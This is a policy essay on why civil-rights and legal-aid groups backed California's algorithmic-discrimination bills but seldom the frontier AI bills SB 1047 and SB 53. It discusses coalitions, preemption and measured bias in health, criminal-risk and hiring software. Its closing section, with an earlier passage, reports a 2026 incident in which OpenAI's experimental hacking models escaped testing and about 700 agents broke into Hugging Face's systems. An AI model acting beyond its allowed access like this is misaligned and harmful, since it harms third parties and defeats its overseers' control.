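The usual explanation is that AI companies fought SB 1047. Fortune (2024) reported in August that OpenAI had written a letter against the bill, arguing that regulation should be left to the federal government and that companies would leave California. An earlier Fortune (2024) article reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator had published their own letters. Google and Meta said the bill would discourage people from sharing code. At least three of the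 four large companies that lobbied against AB 2930 (Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) therefore objected to SB 1047 too.

The bill's supporters were not obviously allied with the companies, either. Pause AI, which endorsed it, had organised protests at the offices of Meta and OpenAI. People in AI-safety circles helped to start the bill. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a sympathetic account that relies mostly on anonymous supporters, traces part of its origin to a woman who had not known that states had senators and who worked out her pitch to one on the drive to his office. This is weak evidence about who funded the later campaign, but it doesn't suggest a well-organised corporate operation.

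The companies did not want SB 1047, but Gebru now makes a different charge. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of marketing their systems as superintelligent while lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation". OpenAI's letter is consistent with that charge, since a company can talk about extinction in public and still oppose binding rules in Sacramento.

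Her charge is stronger against the frontier laws that passed. SB 53 lets a company decide how to manage catastrophic risk as long as it publishes and follows its approach. Bores defended RAISE on television by saying it merely put companies' voluntary safety commitments into law, and TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes New York as acting on the recommendation of companies such as Anthropic. Bores's description understated the version that legislators had passed, which banned some releases, but it fits the amended version fairly well.

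Even so, the source of a concern is weak evidence of whether it is justified. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, argues from the left that companies exaggerate and that their products are still dangerous. Funding is a better guide to whose coalition an organisation should join. A civil-rights group that has spent years fighting a tech company over biased software may reasonably hesitate to sign a letter alongside that company's investors, regardless of its views on the risk from bioweapons.

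### What a computing threshold leaves out

Ayrapetyan pointed out that decision software, not generative AI, was determining access to education, housing, credit and work for millions of Americans. She wrote that these systems were "embedded in institutions we interact with every day", not in the hands of "rogue adversaries". Frontier bills with a threshold of 10^26 operations exclude almost all of these systems.

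The critics are correct about this, and supporters of frontier bills don't dispute it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) distinguished SB 1047, which focused mainly on the development of models, from state laws aimed at harmful outputs, such as Colorado's law on discrimination. When asked why SB 53 concentrated on deaths, cyberattacks and bioweapons, Wiener said in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* that the bill "was never intended to cover the field", and he named algorithmic discrimination among the risks that other bills addressed.

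Algorithmic discrimination bills also left out the harms that frontier bills address. AB 2930 would have done nothing about a model that helped someone make a nerve agent, and nobody criticised Bauer-Kahan for that. A bill that addresses one harm is poor only if it addresses that harm badly or makes other harms harder to address.

Wiener's answer assumes that the other bills will pass. By the end of 2026 California and New York both had frontier laws, but neither had passed a broad discrimination bill, and Colorado had weakened its own. An advocate who heard in 2024 that discrimination would get its own law has some grounds for feeling cheated. But this complaint is about what legislatures did with the discrimination bills, and changing the computing threshold in the frontier bills would not have helped.

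### Rights for people who suffer harm

SB 1047 would not have let someone injured in an AI-enabled attack sue the developer for violating the act. SB 53 and RAISE also leave enforcement to public officials. This is a plausible reason for organisations that work mainly through lawsuits to stay away, and it is consistent with the AB 2930 coalition's request for a private right of action.

Critics of frontier policy have made related points. Gebru told Democracy Now! that companies wanted self-regulation to avoid liability "through existing laws". Dubal found that laws requiring any accountability were especially hard to pass, although she was thinking mainly of discrimination and software that evaluates workers.

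Supporters of RAISE saw public enforcement as normal. In their *Parents Letter to Gov Hochul* (2025), parents who campaigned for the act compared the Attorney General's role to what the state does "in every other high-risk industry". Public enforcement also has a practical basis, because a private lawsuit usually follows an injury, and a frontier bill is meant to make a company act before thousands of people are injured. Frontier bills can give rights to people in a position to warn others, as SB 1047 did for employees.

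The lack of a right to sue does not explain the groups' silence on frontier bills. AB 2930 did not give one either, and most of its coalition supported it anyway.

The argument is more convincing in a broader form. Groups that measure their success by what individual clients can claim would see much more in AB 2930 than in SB 1047, even without a right to sue. AB 2930 would have given a rejected applicant a notice, an explanation and a chance to correct the record, all of which a legal-aid lawyer could have used immediately. SB 1047 might have made her safer, but it would have given her nothing to use in her own case.

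### The groups that said nothing

Researchers, policy analysts and journalists wrote these texts. Equal Rights Advocates, the Greenlining Institute, Legal Aid at Work and the East Bay Community Law Center appear to have published no argument against SB 1047. Ayrapetyan comes closest to linking the two, since she campaigned for AB 2930 and criticised SB 1047, but her organisation is not on either bill's list.

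TechEquity had no recorded position on SB 1047 in June, but that did not mean it agreed with Hanna's critique. Samantha Gordon, its chief program officer, later told CalMatters that the bill's passage marked important progress. She also said that the failure of AB 2930 was one reason California still had "gaping holes" in its AI rules.

The simplest alternative explanation is that frontier bills fell outside many groups' missions. Equal Rights Advocates exists to fight sex discrimination, and a bill about critical infrastructure does not address that. This would explain why AB 2930's supporters backed AB 1018 far more often than SB 53, and why the groups that backed both were mostly unions and others with broader aims. But the lists would look the same if the groups considered frontier risk speculative. Public statements could distinguish the two explanations, and the critics made many, while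 the legal-aid groups seem to have made none. Their silence seems more likely to mean that the bills were outside their field than that they had a considered objection.

Limited staff time must also have mattered. Fortune reported that California lawmakers were considering dozens of AI-related bills in 2024, and most of these groups also work on other issues, such as rent, wages and schools. But a staff shortage would have kept groups away from algorithmic discrimination bills too, so it can explain only part of the difference.

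A lack of technical expertise does not fully explain why many groups kept away from frontier bills. The AB 2930 coalition knew employment software well enough to spot the loophole in "controlling factor", and few employment lawyers could have said anything as useful about a shutdown requirement or a computing threshold. But a group without the expertise to draft amendments could still sign someone else's letter. The Latino Community Foundation, which is not a technical organization, supported SB 1047.

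The people an organisation serves also shape its agenda. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, backed two bills in 2024 on digital copies of performers, an issue its members had recently gone on strike over. Legal-aid groups have clients instead of members, and those clients need help with eviction notices and lost wages. Still, an organisation's leaders have some freedom to look further ahead. SEIU California supported SB 1047 even though its members' most immediate problems with AI were at work.

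Groups may also have left the matter to an ally. Economic Security California Action supported AB 2930 and co-sponsored SB 1047, so it was well placed to speak for other groups or ask them to join. It may never have asked, or they may have declined. Other allies gave them no clear position to follow, since the Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted SB 1047 amended and Consumer Watchdog noted that AB 2930 had faced criticism "within the privacy world". Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed SB 1047, and a group that needed Democratic votes for its own bill might have preferred to avoid that fight. This last explanation is a guess, since no organisation seems to have given it as a reason.

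The groups' missions and limited staff together fit the records best. The researchers' critique may have helped by giving busy organisations a respectable reason not to take on frontier bills, but it is hard to find a group on AB 2930's list that cited it. The balance of reasons is different for research institutes, because choosing what to criticise is much of their work. In late 2026 the AI Now Institute sent Congress a statement on a permitting bill that critics considered a giveaway to the data-centre industry, according to the notes for *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. An institute focused on the industry's power and resource use can have plenty to say about AI without addressing frontier bills.

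### After the incidents of 2026

None of the leading critics appears to have changed position since the Hugging Face break-in. Two months later, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) wrote in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* that policymakers were falling for "the narrative of Big Tech". They repeated the claim in *The AI Con* that the evidence for catastrophic scenarios is "thin", or even nonexistent. They also recommended Eryk Salvaggio's essay "Models Don't Go Rogue", which disputes that OpenAI's models had "escaped containment". In the notes to their November podcast, Bender and Hanna criticised leading Democrats for getting closer to "'AI safety' grifters".

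Gebru, who won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026, told Democracy Now! in October that claims of existential risk were overblown. A month later, in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), she talked to the journalist Gil Duran about the environmental damage from data centres and the "cult-like" behaviour of technology executives.

Salvaggio's objection weakens the case for frontier bills less than it might seem. Even if the agents had no wish to escape and OpenAI had merely designed its test badly, the company would still have let its software break into someone else's computers, and the case for outside inspection would be just as strong. Gebru calls today's systems "faulty" and "unreliable", and her paper with Torres recommends building systems for defined tasks so that engineers can develop safety protocols for them. Someone who believes this has reason to want binding tests of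 large models, even without believing in superintelligence.

Some organisations with similar suspicions of the industry have followed that reasoning. Evan Greer, director of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, said in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that nobody could trust "self-interested billionaires" to write the rules, but that people should believe them about the danger. She asked for strict regulation to address existing and future harm without undermining open-source models or entrenching the largest companies. The group has run many prominent campaigns against the use of AI for surveillance and warfare.

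In March 2026, four months before the break-in, the Center for AI and Digital Policy moved closer to the AI-safety groups by joining Pause AI and the Future of Life Institute in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement on keeping humans in charge of AI. Ayrapetyan was a fellow at the center when she criticised SB 1047, but her article expressed her own views, so the endorsement may not mean that anyone changed their mind.

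The American left was arguing about the same question in its magazines. In September 2026 Jacobin published both Phillips's defence of taking AI risk seriously and Seymour's attack on "doomsaying". It also ran Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), in which he argued that nobody needed to wait for a future catastrophe to see the damage. He cited war and health care as examples of fields where people rely on AI that is not ready.

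## When rights groups have backed frontier bills

Ayrapetyan, who had criticised SB 1047 as a bill about "hypothetical future harms", signed a letter supporting another frontier bill, SB 53, in August 2025 on behalf of the Center for AI and Digital Policy. In the letter, which Encode (2025) published, the signatories told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that the benefits of "avoiding catastrophic harm" greatly outweighed the bill's cost. Most of the 34 signatories were AI-safety organisations, researchers and small companies.

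Ayrapetyan may not have changed her mind about the risks. The letter quoted a finding by the governor's working group that the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was "unclear but growing". The letter argued that SB 53 would help to gather more evidence. Someone can consider a risk speculative and still support a bill that makes companies publish what they know about it. Fei-Fei Li, whose doubts Ayrapetyan had cited against SB 1047, was one of the working group's three leaders.

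Other organisations gave reasons that had less to do with catastrophe.

### Public computing and corporate power

Economic Security California Action co-sponsored both frontier bills, but its emphasis changed. In the group's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), director Teri Olle said that big technology companies had "put profits over the public interest" for decades. A year later, its *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025) began with CalCompute, a planned public cloud computing cluster that the group called a "public option" for researchers, start-ups and public institutions.

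The argument for CalCompute is about who can afford to study AI. In its April 2025 analysis of SB 53, the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a newspaper report that Meta wanted to acquire 350,000 specialised chips, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68. An economic-justice group can care about that gap even if it has no view on bioweapons.

If the Legislature provides the money, SB 53 creates a consortium of 14 people to plan the CalCompute cluster, but not to build it. Three seats go to labour organisations and three to groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The consortium must recommend how CalCompute can prioritise the state's existing public workforce. SEIU California, which represents many public employees, had an obvious interest in that provision, but it may have backed the bill for other reasons.

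SB 1047 would also have created the CalCompute cluster. In March 2024, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024) wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee, offering to support the bill if it was amended. The letter introduced SB 1047 as a bill to establish the cluster, though most of the bill was about the duties of frontier developers. A group's registered position covers a whole bill, but the group may care mainly about one part.

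SB 1047 also had some appeal for people worried about corporate power. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June 2024 version required developers selling access to a covered model to publish uniform prices, and barred them from unlawful discrimination or anti-competitive conduct in deciding who got access. Accountable Tech (2024) welcomed the bill's passage through the Assembly that August and singled out safety testing before release and outside audits. A critic of the industry could want both checks for almost any powerful product.

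### Oakland Privacy and the whistleblowers

Oakland Privacy moved from "support if amended" on SB 1047 to support for SB 53, but SB 53 initially had little in common with the earlier bill. When Oakland Privacy and the Center for AI and Digital Policy were listed as supporters in April 2025, SB 53 contained only CalCompute and whistleblower protections. It did not require developers to publish a safety framework or report incidents. At that point, the bill had 16 supporters and no registered opponents.

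The whistleblower protections covered any employee of a large developer who had reasonable cause to believe that its activities posed a "critical risk", or that it had misled people about such a risk. An employee who suffered retaliation could sue and recover legal fees. If she showed that her report had contributed to her dismissal, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. AB 2930 had not given job applicants a similar private right of action.

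Tracy Rosenberg, Oakland Privacy's advocacy director, said her group had supported the early draft of SB 53 partly because of its whistleblower protections, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final text disappointed her. Rosenberg said the law was "nowhere near good enough" if it was the only AI safety law California would ever pass. Amendments in early September had excluded contractors and limited protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 1047 would have also covered contractors and advisers.

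Rosenberg also overstated the burden on whistleblowers, saying that they would have to "demonstrably prove" that a safety problem would cause enormous damage. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the final version of SB 53 requires only that an employee in a covered job have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act's disclosure rules. But SB 53 does not protect an engineer outside the safety team who notices the same danger.

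Neither version was designed to address discrimination. If an employee of a large AI developer reported that its hiring product rejects qualified Black applicants, SB 53 would not protect her, because that is not a catastrophic risk. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which already covers employees who report violations of state or federal law. Oakland Privacy's interest in whistleblowers came from its work on transparency and oversight, and doesn't suggest that the group saw SB 53 as a civil-rights bill.

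The committee's list of 11 September still shows Oakland Privacy in support, six days after the amendments that Rosenberg regretted. Being on the list is good evidence that a group joined the campaign, but not that it liked the result.

### The comparison with social media

In a letter of 24 September 2025, published by Encode (2025), twenty-three organisations gave Newsom another reason to sign SB 53. They wrote that policymakers had failed to act when social media was new and that young people had been harmed as a result. They argued that two social-media whistleblowers, Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar, might have come forward years earlier if the law had protected them.

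The signatories included the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the Center for Digital Democracy and Rights4Girls. Most of the others worked on children, families or technology. The letter connects a frontier bill to people these groups serve by stating that millions of young people already use platforms with advanced AI built in. It does not mention discrimination or civil rights.

The letter's four main arguments repeat the August letter, largely word for word. One passage has companies reporting incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, as the bill then required, but a later passage has them reporting to the Attorney General, as an earlier version of the bill had required.

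Organisations often sign a text someone else drafted, and signing still commits them publicly. But a shared letter is weaker evidence of each group's views than Rosenberg's interview, because a group can sign without weighing every argument in it.

### Support without a stated reason

TechEquity is the most important exception, since it lobbied for AB 2930, co-sponsored AB 1018 and supported SB 53. It did not sign the August letter, so it probably registered its support separately. Samantha Gordon's 2024 comments to CalMatters are the best guide to its thinking. She welcomed the passage of SB 1047 and SB 892, Padilla's bill on standards for government AI contracts, and said California still needed laws on discrimination, disclosure, transparency and which uses of AI to ban.

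SB 53 offered some disclosure and transparency but nothing else on Gordon's list. TechEquity apparently saw the bill as one part of a larger programme of regulation, a view that does not require accepting the safety groups' ranking of risks. This would explain why the organisation could praise a frontier bill and complain about the missing discrimination law in the same interview.

The Latino Community Foundation's reasons for backing SB 1047 are harder to identify. According to Governing's *What Do California Latinos Think About AI?*, the foundation published a poll of California Latinos less than two weeks after the Legislature sent Newsom that year's AI bills. In it, 56 percent called AI "just a new tool", and the other 44 percent thought it was a bad idea that would take people's jobs. The foundation therefore had reason to want AI regulated, but SB 1047 would not have protected jobs.

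By the time of the veto, the National Organization for Women, a major women's-rights group, had also backed SB 1047, though it does not appear on the committee's list from June. It is much closer to a traditional civil-rights organisation than most of the bill's supporters.

The Greenlining Institute took no position on either frontier bill, but it sent comments to Newsom's working group on frontier models, asking for requirements that would involve communities in AI development. Lin, a technology equity fellow at the institute, described SB 1047 as "a comprehensive bill" to ensure responsible and safe innovation, and argued that AI would be equitable only if equity was part of every aspect of the policy framework. Greenlining seems to have wanted frontier policy to include equity, so its absence from the lists does not mean that it considered the subject outside its work. SB 53 included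 equity only in its plans for CalCompute.

### Why SB 53 was easier to support

The features these groups praised do not explain why more of them supported SB 53 than SB 1047, because SB 1047 was stronger on most of those features. Both bills included CalCompute, and SB 1047 had broader whistleblower protections, outside audits and a ban on releasing dangerous models.

SB 53 gave potential supporters less to object to than SB 1047 had. It has no new liability for harm, no shutdown requirement and no "know-your-customer" rules for cloud companies, all of which critics of SB 1047 had complained about, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

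The know-your-customer rules were probably a particular problem for privacy groups. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 required companies that rented out enough computing power to train a covered model to record the customer's identity, payment details and internet addresses, keep the records for seven years, and give them to the state on request. Groups that campaign against surveillance usually oppose this kind of record-keeping. SB 53 left these rules out, which may be part of why Oakland Privacy dropped its conditions, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation still did not back the bill.

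SB 53 also began as a smaller bill. Oakland Privacy and the Center for AI and Digital Policy already supported it by the time Wiener added the duties on safety frameworks and incident reports in July 2025, and continuing their support took less effort than signing on would have. TechEquity and SEIU California had joined by the July hearing.

SB 53 was also politically easier to support than SB 1047. Groups that endorsed SB 1047 in September 2024 were asking Newsom to sign a bill he had doubts about, against the advice of Pelosi and other Democrats. In 2025, groups could present their support for SB 53 as support for the recommendations of Newsom's own experts. The bill also appealed to organisations that distrust large technology companies, because its main duties applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which spared small firms and non-profits most of the burden.

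Industry opponents had taken up the critics' argument. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complained that SB 53 would make developers prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", according to the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Ayrapetyan had made nearly the same complaint about SB 1047. An advocate for algorithmic discrimination law who repeated it in 2025 would have helped companies that wanted less regulation of both algorithmic discrimination and frontier AI.

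### The AI Civil Rights Act and preemption

In Congress, the nearest equivalent to AB 2930 is the AI Civil Rights Act. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced it in September 2024, and he and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York reintroduced it in December 2025. It would bar companies from offering or using algorithms that discriminate in decisions on matters such as work, housing and credit, and require them to evaluate a system before use and assess its effects afterwards. It would also let injured people sue, a right the AB 2930 coalition had requested without success. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law endorsed it.

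An organisation can endorse the AI Civil Rights Act without taking a view on federal frontier bills. Endorsements in California do not show where civil-rights groups stand on the proposals of 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the draft SAFE AI Act, the ban sought by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and the bill that Anthropic circulated. A group that welcomed California's disclosure rules might still object to a federal bill because of its effect on state law.

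Civil-rights groups have a stake in federal frontier bills that they did not have in California's SB 53. California could enact SB 53 without affecting AB 1018, its algorithmic discrimination bill, so a legal-aid group lost nothing by ignoring SB 53. A federal frontier law with a broad preemption clause could displace state discrimination laws. For example, a rejected job applicant in Colorado could lose her new right to correct false data because of a law mainly about cyberattacks and bioweapons.

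The negotiations over the proposed moratorium on state AI laws show how a deal can divide the groups that oppose preemption. In June 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had objected to the moratorium, agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate. The compromise would have cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws, including those on children's online safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness, as long as they did not burden AI too heavily. It had no comparable exemption for laws on algorithmic discrimination. Blackburn abandoned the compromise within about a day, and the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

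The compromise did not offer federal frontier rules in exchange for preemption. But it would have preserved some of the laws that parents' groups and musicians cared about most, while people rejected by hiring software would have had to rely on older civil-rights statutes. A bargain that did include frontier rules could divide opponents of preemption in the same way, with safety groups among those who gained.

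Civil-rights groups have a reason to work with safety groups early. The moratorium threatened frontier bills too, and Encode campaigned against it. Congress will find it harder to win over a safety group with frontier rules alone if that group has promised its allies to reject any deal that overrides algorithmic discrimination laws.

It also gives them a reason for distrust, as in the bargaining over SB 53. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's co-sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had worried about insiders revealing trade secrets, and that Encode took those concerns seriously and looked for a balance. Encode may have seen narrower whistleblower protections as a reasonable concession to get the country's first frontier law, but those protections were a large part of Oakland Privacy's reason for supporting the bill. A safety group in Washington might likewise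 think it reasonable to give up state laws on hiring software in exchange for binding tests of frontier models.

Preemption can be narrower than that. The final amendments to SB 53 stopped cities and counties from regulating frontier models, and the act lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal standard on catastrophic risk if that standard is at least as strict as the act's own. Neither provision targets rules for hiring software. Anthropic wrote in its letter supporting SB 53 that frontier safety was "ideally addressed at the federal level". A rights group could accept that if the federal law displaced only state rules on frontier safety, so the wording of the preemption clause would matter more to such a group than almost anything else in the bill.

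### How far support has spread

SB 53 had 16 registered supporters in April 2025, 38 in July and 54 in September, counting Encode once. About half of the 16 that joined between July and September worked with children, young people or families. The others included Anthropic, the Future of Life Institute and the California Federation of Labor Unions. None was a general civil-rights or legal-aid organisation.

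Support for frontier bills among AB 2930's thirteen supporters changed very little between SB 1047 and SB 53. TechEquity was the only one that backed SB 53 after not appearing on SB 1047's list of supporters. The National Organization for Women and the Latino Community Foundation supported SB 1047 but are not on SB 53's list. If civil-rights groups were steadily becoming more supportive of frontier bills, at least one of the two should have backed SB 53, which was milder and had a better chance of becoming law.

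The evidence therefore suggests that a few organisations backed frontier bills for their own reasons, while children's groups and, to a lesser extent, unions showed a real trend towards supporting them. Children's groups had an argument about social media that linked frontier rules to the families they served. Civil-rights groups have had no similar argument, because neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 required frontier developers to look for discrimination.

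## Measured harms from decision systems and from frontier models

Critics of frontier bills argued that the harms of decision software were documented while those of frontier models were speculative, and trade associations later borrowed the argument. Researchers have measured large disparities in decision software, although a disparity doesn't prove unlawful discrimination. After the events of 2026, the harms of frontier models were much less speculative than when Hanna and Ayrapetyan made the argument in 2024.

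### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

The best-known measurement comes from a 2019 study of commercial software that American health systems used to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared one widely used algorithm's risk scores with signs of how ill the patients were. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Among patients the algorithm rated as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

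The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost and used that as a measure of need. Suppose two patients have the same heart disease, but one has trouble getting appointments and so costs her insurer $7,000 a year instead of $12,000. The algorithm would rank her as healthier. This happened more often to Black patients because they had less access to care. It is a clear example of disparate impact because nobody had to intend it. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

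They later developed a corrected algorithm that was both fairer and more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Defenders of Colorado's law argue that a company looking for discrimination may find an error, and this result supports them. But the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and it measured who would qualify for help, not how many patients became sicker or died without it. The published results did not name the algorithm, so a patient could not have learned from them whether it had scored her.

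### COMPAS and the conflict between measures of fairness

COMPAS is software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants as higher-risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high score meant much the same thing for both groups. In ProPublica's own data, 63 percent of Black defendants with higher-risk scores did reoffend, as did 59 percent of white defendants with such scores.

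Both sides had their figures right. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 defendants each, and the police will rearrest 500 people in group A and 200 in group B. In each group, the tool labels 60 percent of the people who will be rearrested high-risk, and 75 percent of its high-risk labels are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People the police will rearrest | 500 | 200 |
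| People they will not rearrest | 500 | 800 |
| Correct high-risk labels | 300 | 120 |
| Wrong high-risk labels | 100 | 40 |
| Share of high-risk labels that are correct | 300 ÷ 400 = 75% | 120 ÷ 160 = 75% |
| False-positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

The false-positive rate is the share of people the tool labels high-risk among those who will not be rearrested. These people are four times as likely to get the label in group A as in group B, even though the label is equally reliable in both groups.

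The gap follows from arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that the police will rearrest, *t* the share of those people whom the tool labels high-risk, and *v* the share of high-risk labels that are correct. Correct labels then make up *tp* of the group. For every correct label there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones, and these fall on the 1 − *p* of the group who will not be rearrested. So the false-positive rate is

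*t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*.

Suppose a tool flags the same share of actual cases in two groups, and the same share of its flags are correct in each. If actual cases are more common in one group, the tool's false-positive rates must differ, unless it flags nobody wrongly or catches no actual cases. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017 in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

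A court could equalise the false-positive rates by using a stricter cut-off for group A, but other measures would then differ between the groups. Suppose the new cut-off wrongly labels 25 people in group A as high-risk, a false-positive rate of 5 percent, and correctly labels 150. A high-risk label would be correct 86 percent of the time in group A and 75 percent in group B. The tool would also miss 70 percent of the people in group A who will be rearrested, compared with 40 percent in group B.

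*Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* defines the terms researchers use for several of these standards. Demographic parity requires the tool to label the same share of each group. The original tool fails this test because it labels 40 percent of group A and 16 percent of group B. Equal opportunity requires equal true-positive rates, and the tool passes because its rate is 60 percent in both groups. Equalized odds requires equal false-positive rates as well, and the tool fails because those rates differ.

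A legislature that tells companies to prevent discrimination has to choose how to measure it or let someone else choose. AB 2930 covered only "unlawful" impacts, which left that choice to existing civil-rights law and the courts.

ProPublica and Northpointe could observe new charges but not every new crime, and no choice of measure can solve that problem. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will look more dangerous in the data, much as patients with poor access to doctors looked healthier.

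In July 2016, two months after ProPublica's article, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges continue to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, provided the scores came with written warnings about the software's limits.

### Hiring software

Employers rarely learn how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, so audits of hiring tools usually compare selection rates, as demographic parity does. American regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. They divide a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate to get the impact ratio, and a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation. The furniture maker's tool passed 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.5.

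*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest audit of tools in actual use. It uses data on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the applicants had played online games that the vendor pymetrics meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed or trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on the games of at least 50 current employees, and the model recommended applicants who played in similar ways. Pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

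Across all jobs, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The impact ratio was 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold, and researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result. But under American guidelines, discrimination is assessed job by job. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.62 percent of positions with enough data had both an impact ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a gap that was statistically significant after correction for the number of positions tested. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to these positions. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications.

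These disparities are harder to dismiss as carelessness because Pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built, and playing a game does not obviously reveal anyone's race. The study does not show how many disparities were unlawful, because it did not test whether the games predicted performance at work. An employer could defend a disparity by showing that they did. Only 40 percent of applicants stated their race, so the researchers probably missed some disparities. The data are from before the end of 2022, so they do not describe the software employers use now.

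The researchers also found that 4 percent of people who applied for ten positions were recommended for none of them, more than chance would predict. An audit of a single employer would miss this pattern. When the researchers ran a sample of applicants through models for jobs they had not applied for, every applicant would have passed at least one. But an applicant would have needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of total rejection below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the models had judged people independently.

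More recent software may discriminate in different ways. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 general language models on 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real entry-level jobs. The two applicants in each pair were identical except for their names, one typical of white Americans and the other of Black Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose the applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap an earlier experiment found among large American employers. Of the 13 models released from 2024 onwards, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap.

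A preference for either group is unequal treatment, and the change within three years suggests that a single test before sale is not enough. But an experiment that varies only the name can detect only reactions to names. The furniture maker's tool, which marks applicants down for years spent raising children, would pass because both applicants in each pair have the same career history. Gao and colleagues also did not test finished hiring products, which may combine a language model with other filters.

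### Mobley v. Workday

The most important lawsuit over hiring software has not yet established whether the software discriminates. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In May 2025 a federal court in California provisionally allowed older applicants to join his age-discrimination claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the claims under California law, partly because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

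On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to reject wider classes of applicants alleging discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined the age group. The court will hear arguments on the wider classes in March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

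So far, the rulings show only that the claims are serious enough to continue. But the arguments help explain why legal-aid groups wanted discrimination bills even though discrimination was already illegal. More than three years after Mobley sued, the two sides still disagree about which applicants the software scored. AB 2930 would have required employers to notify each applicant before using such a tool. The notice would not have proved discrimination, but it would have given applicants a record that the tool was used.

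### What frontier models had done by December 2026

OpenAI and Hugging Face both acknowledge the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which makes it better established than many claims about hiring software. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of experimental models, which escaped. About 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, then attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's research infrastructure. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect any other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

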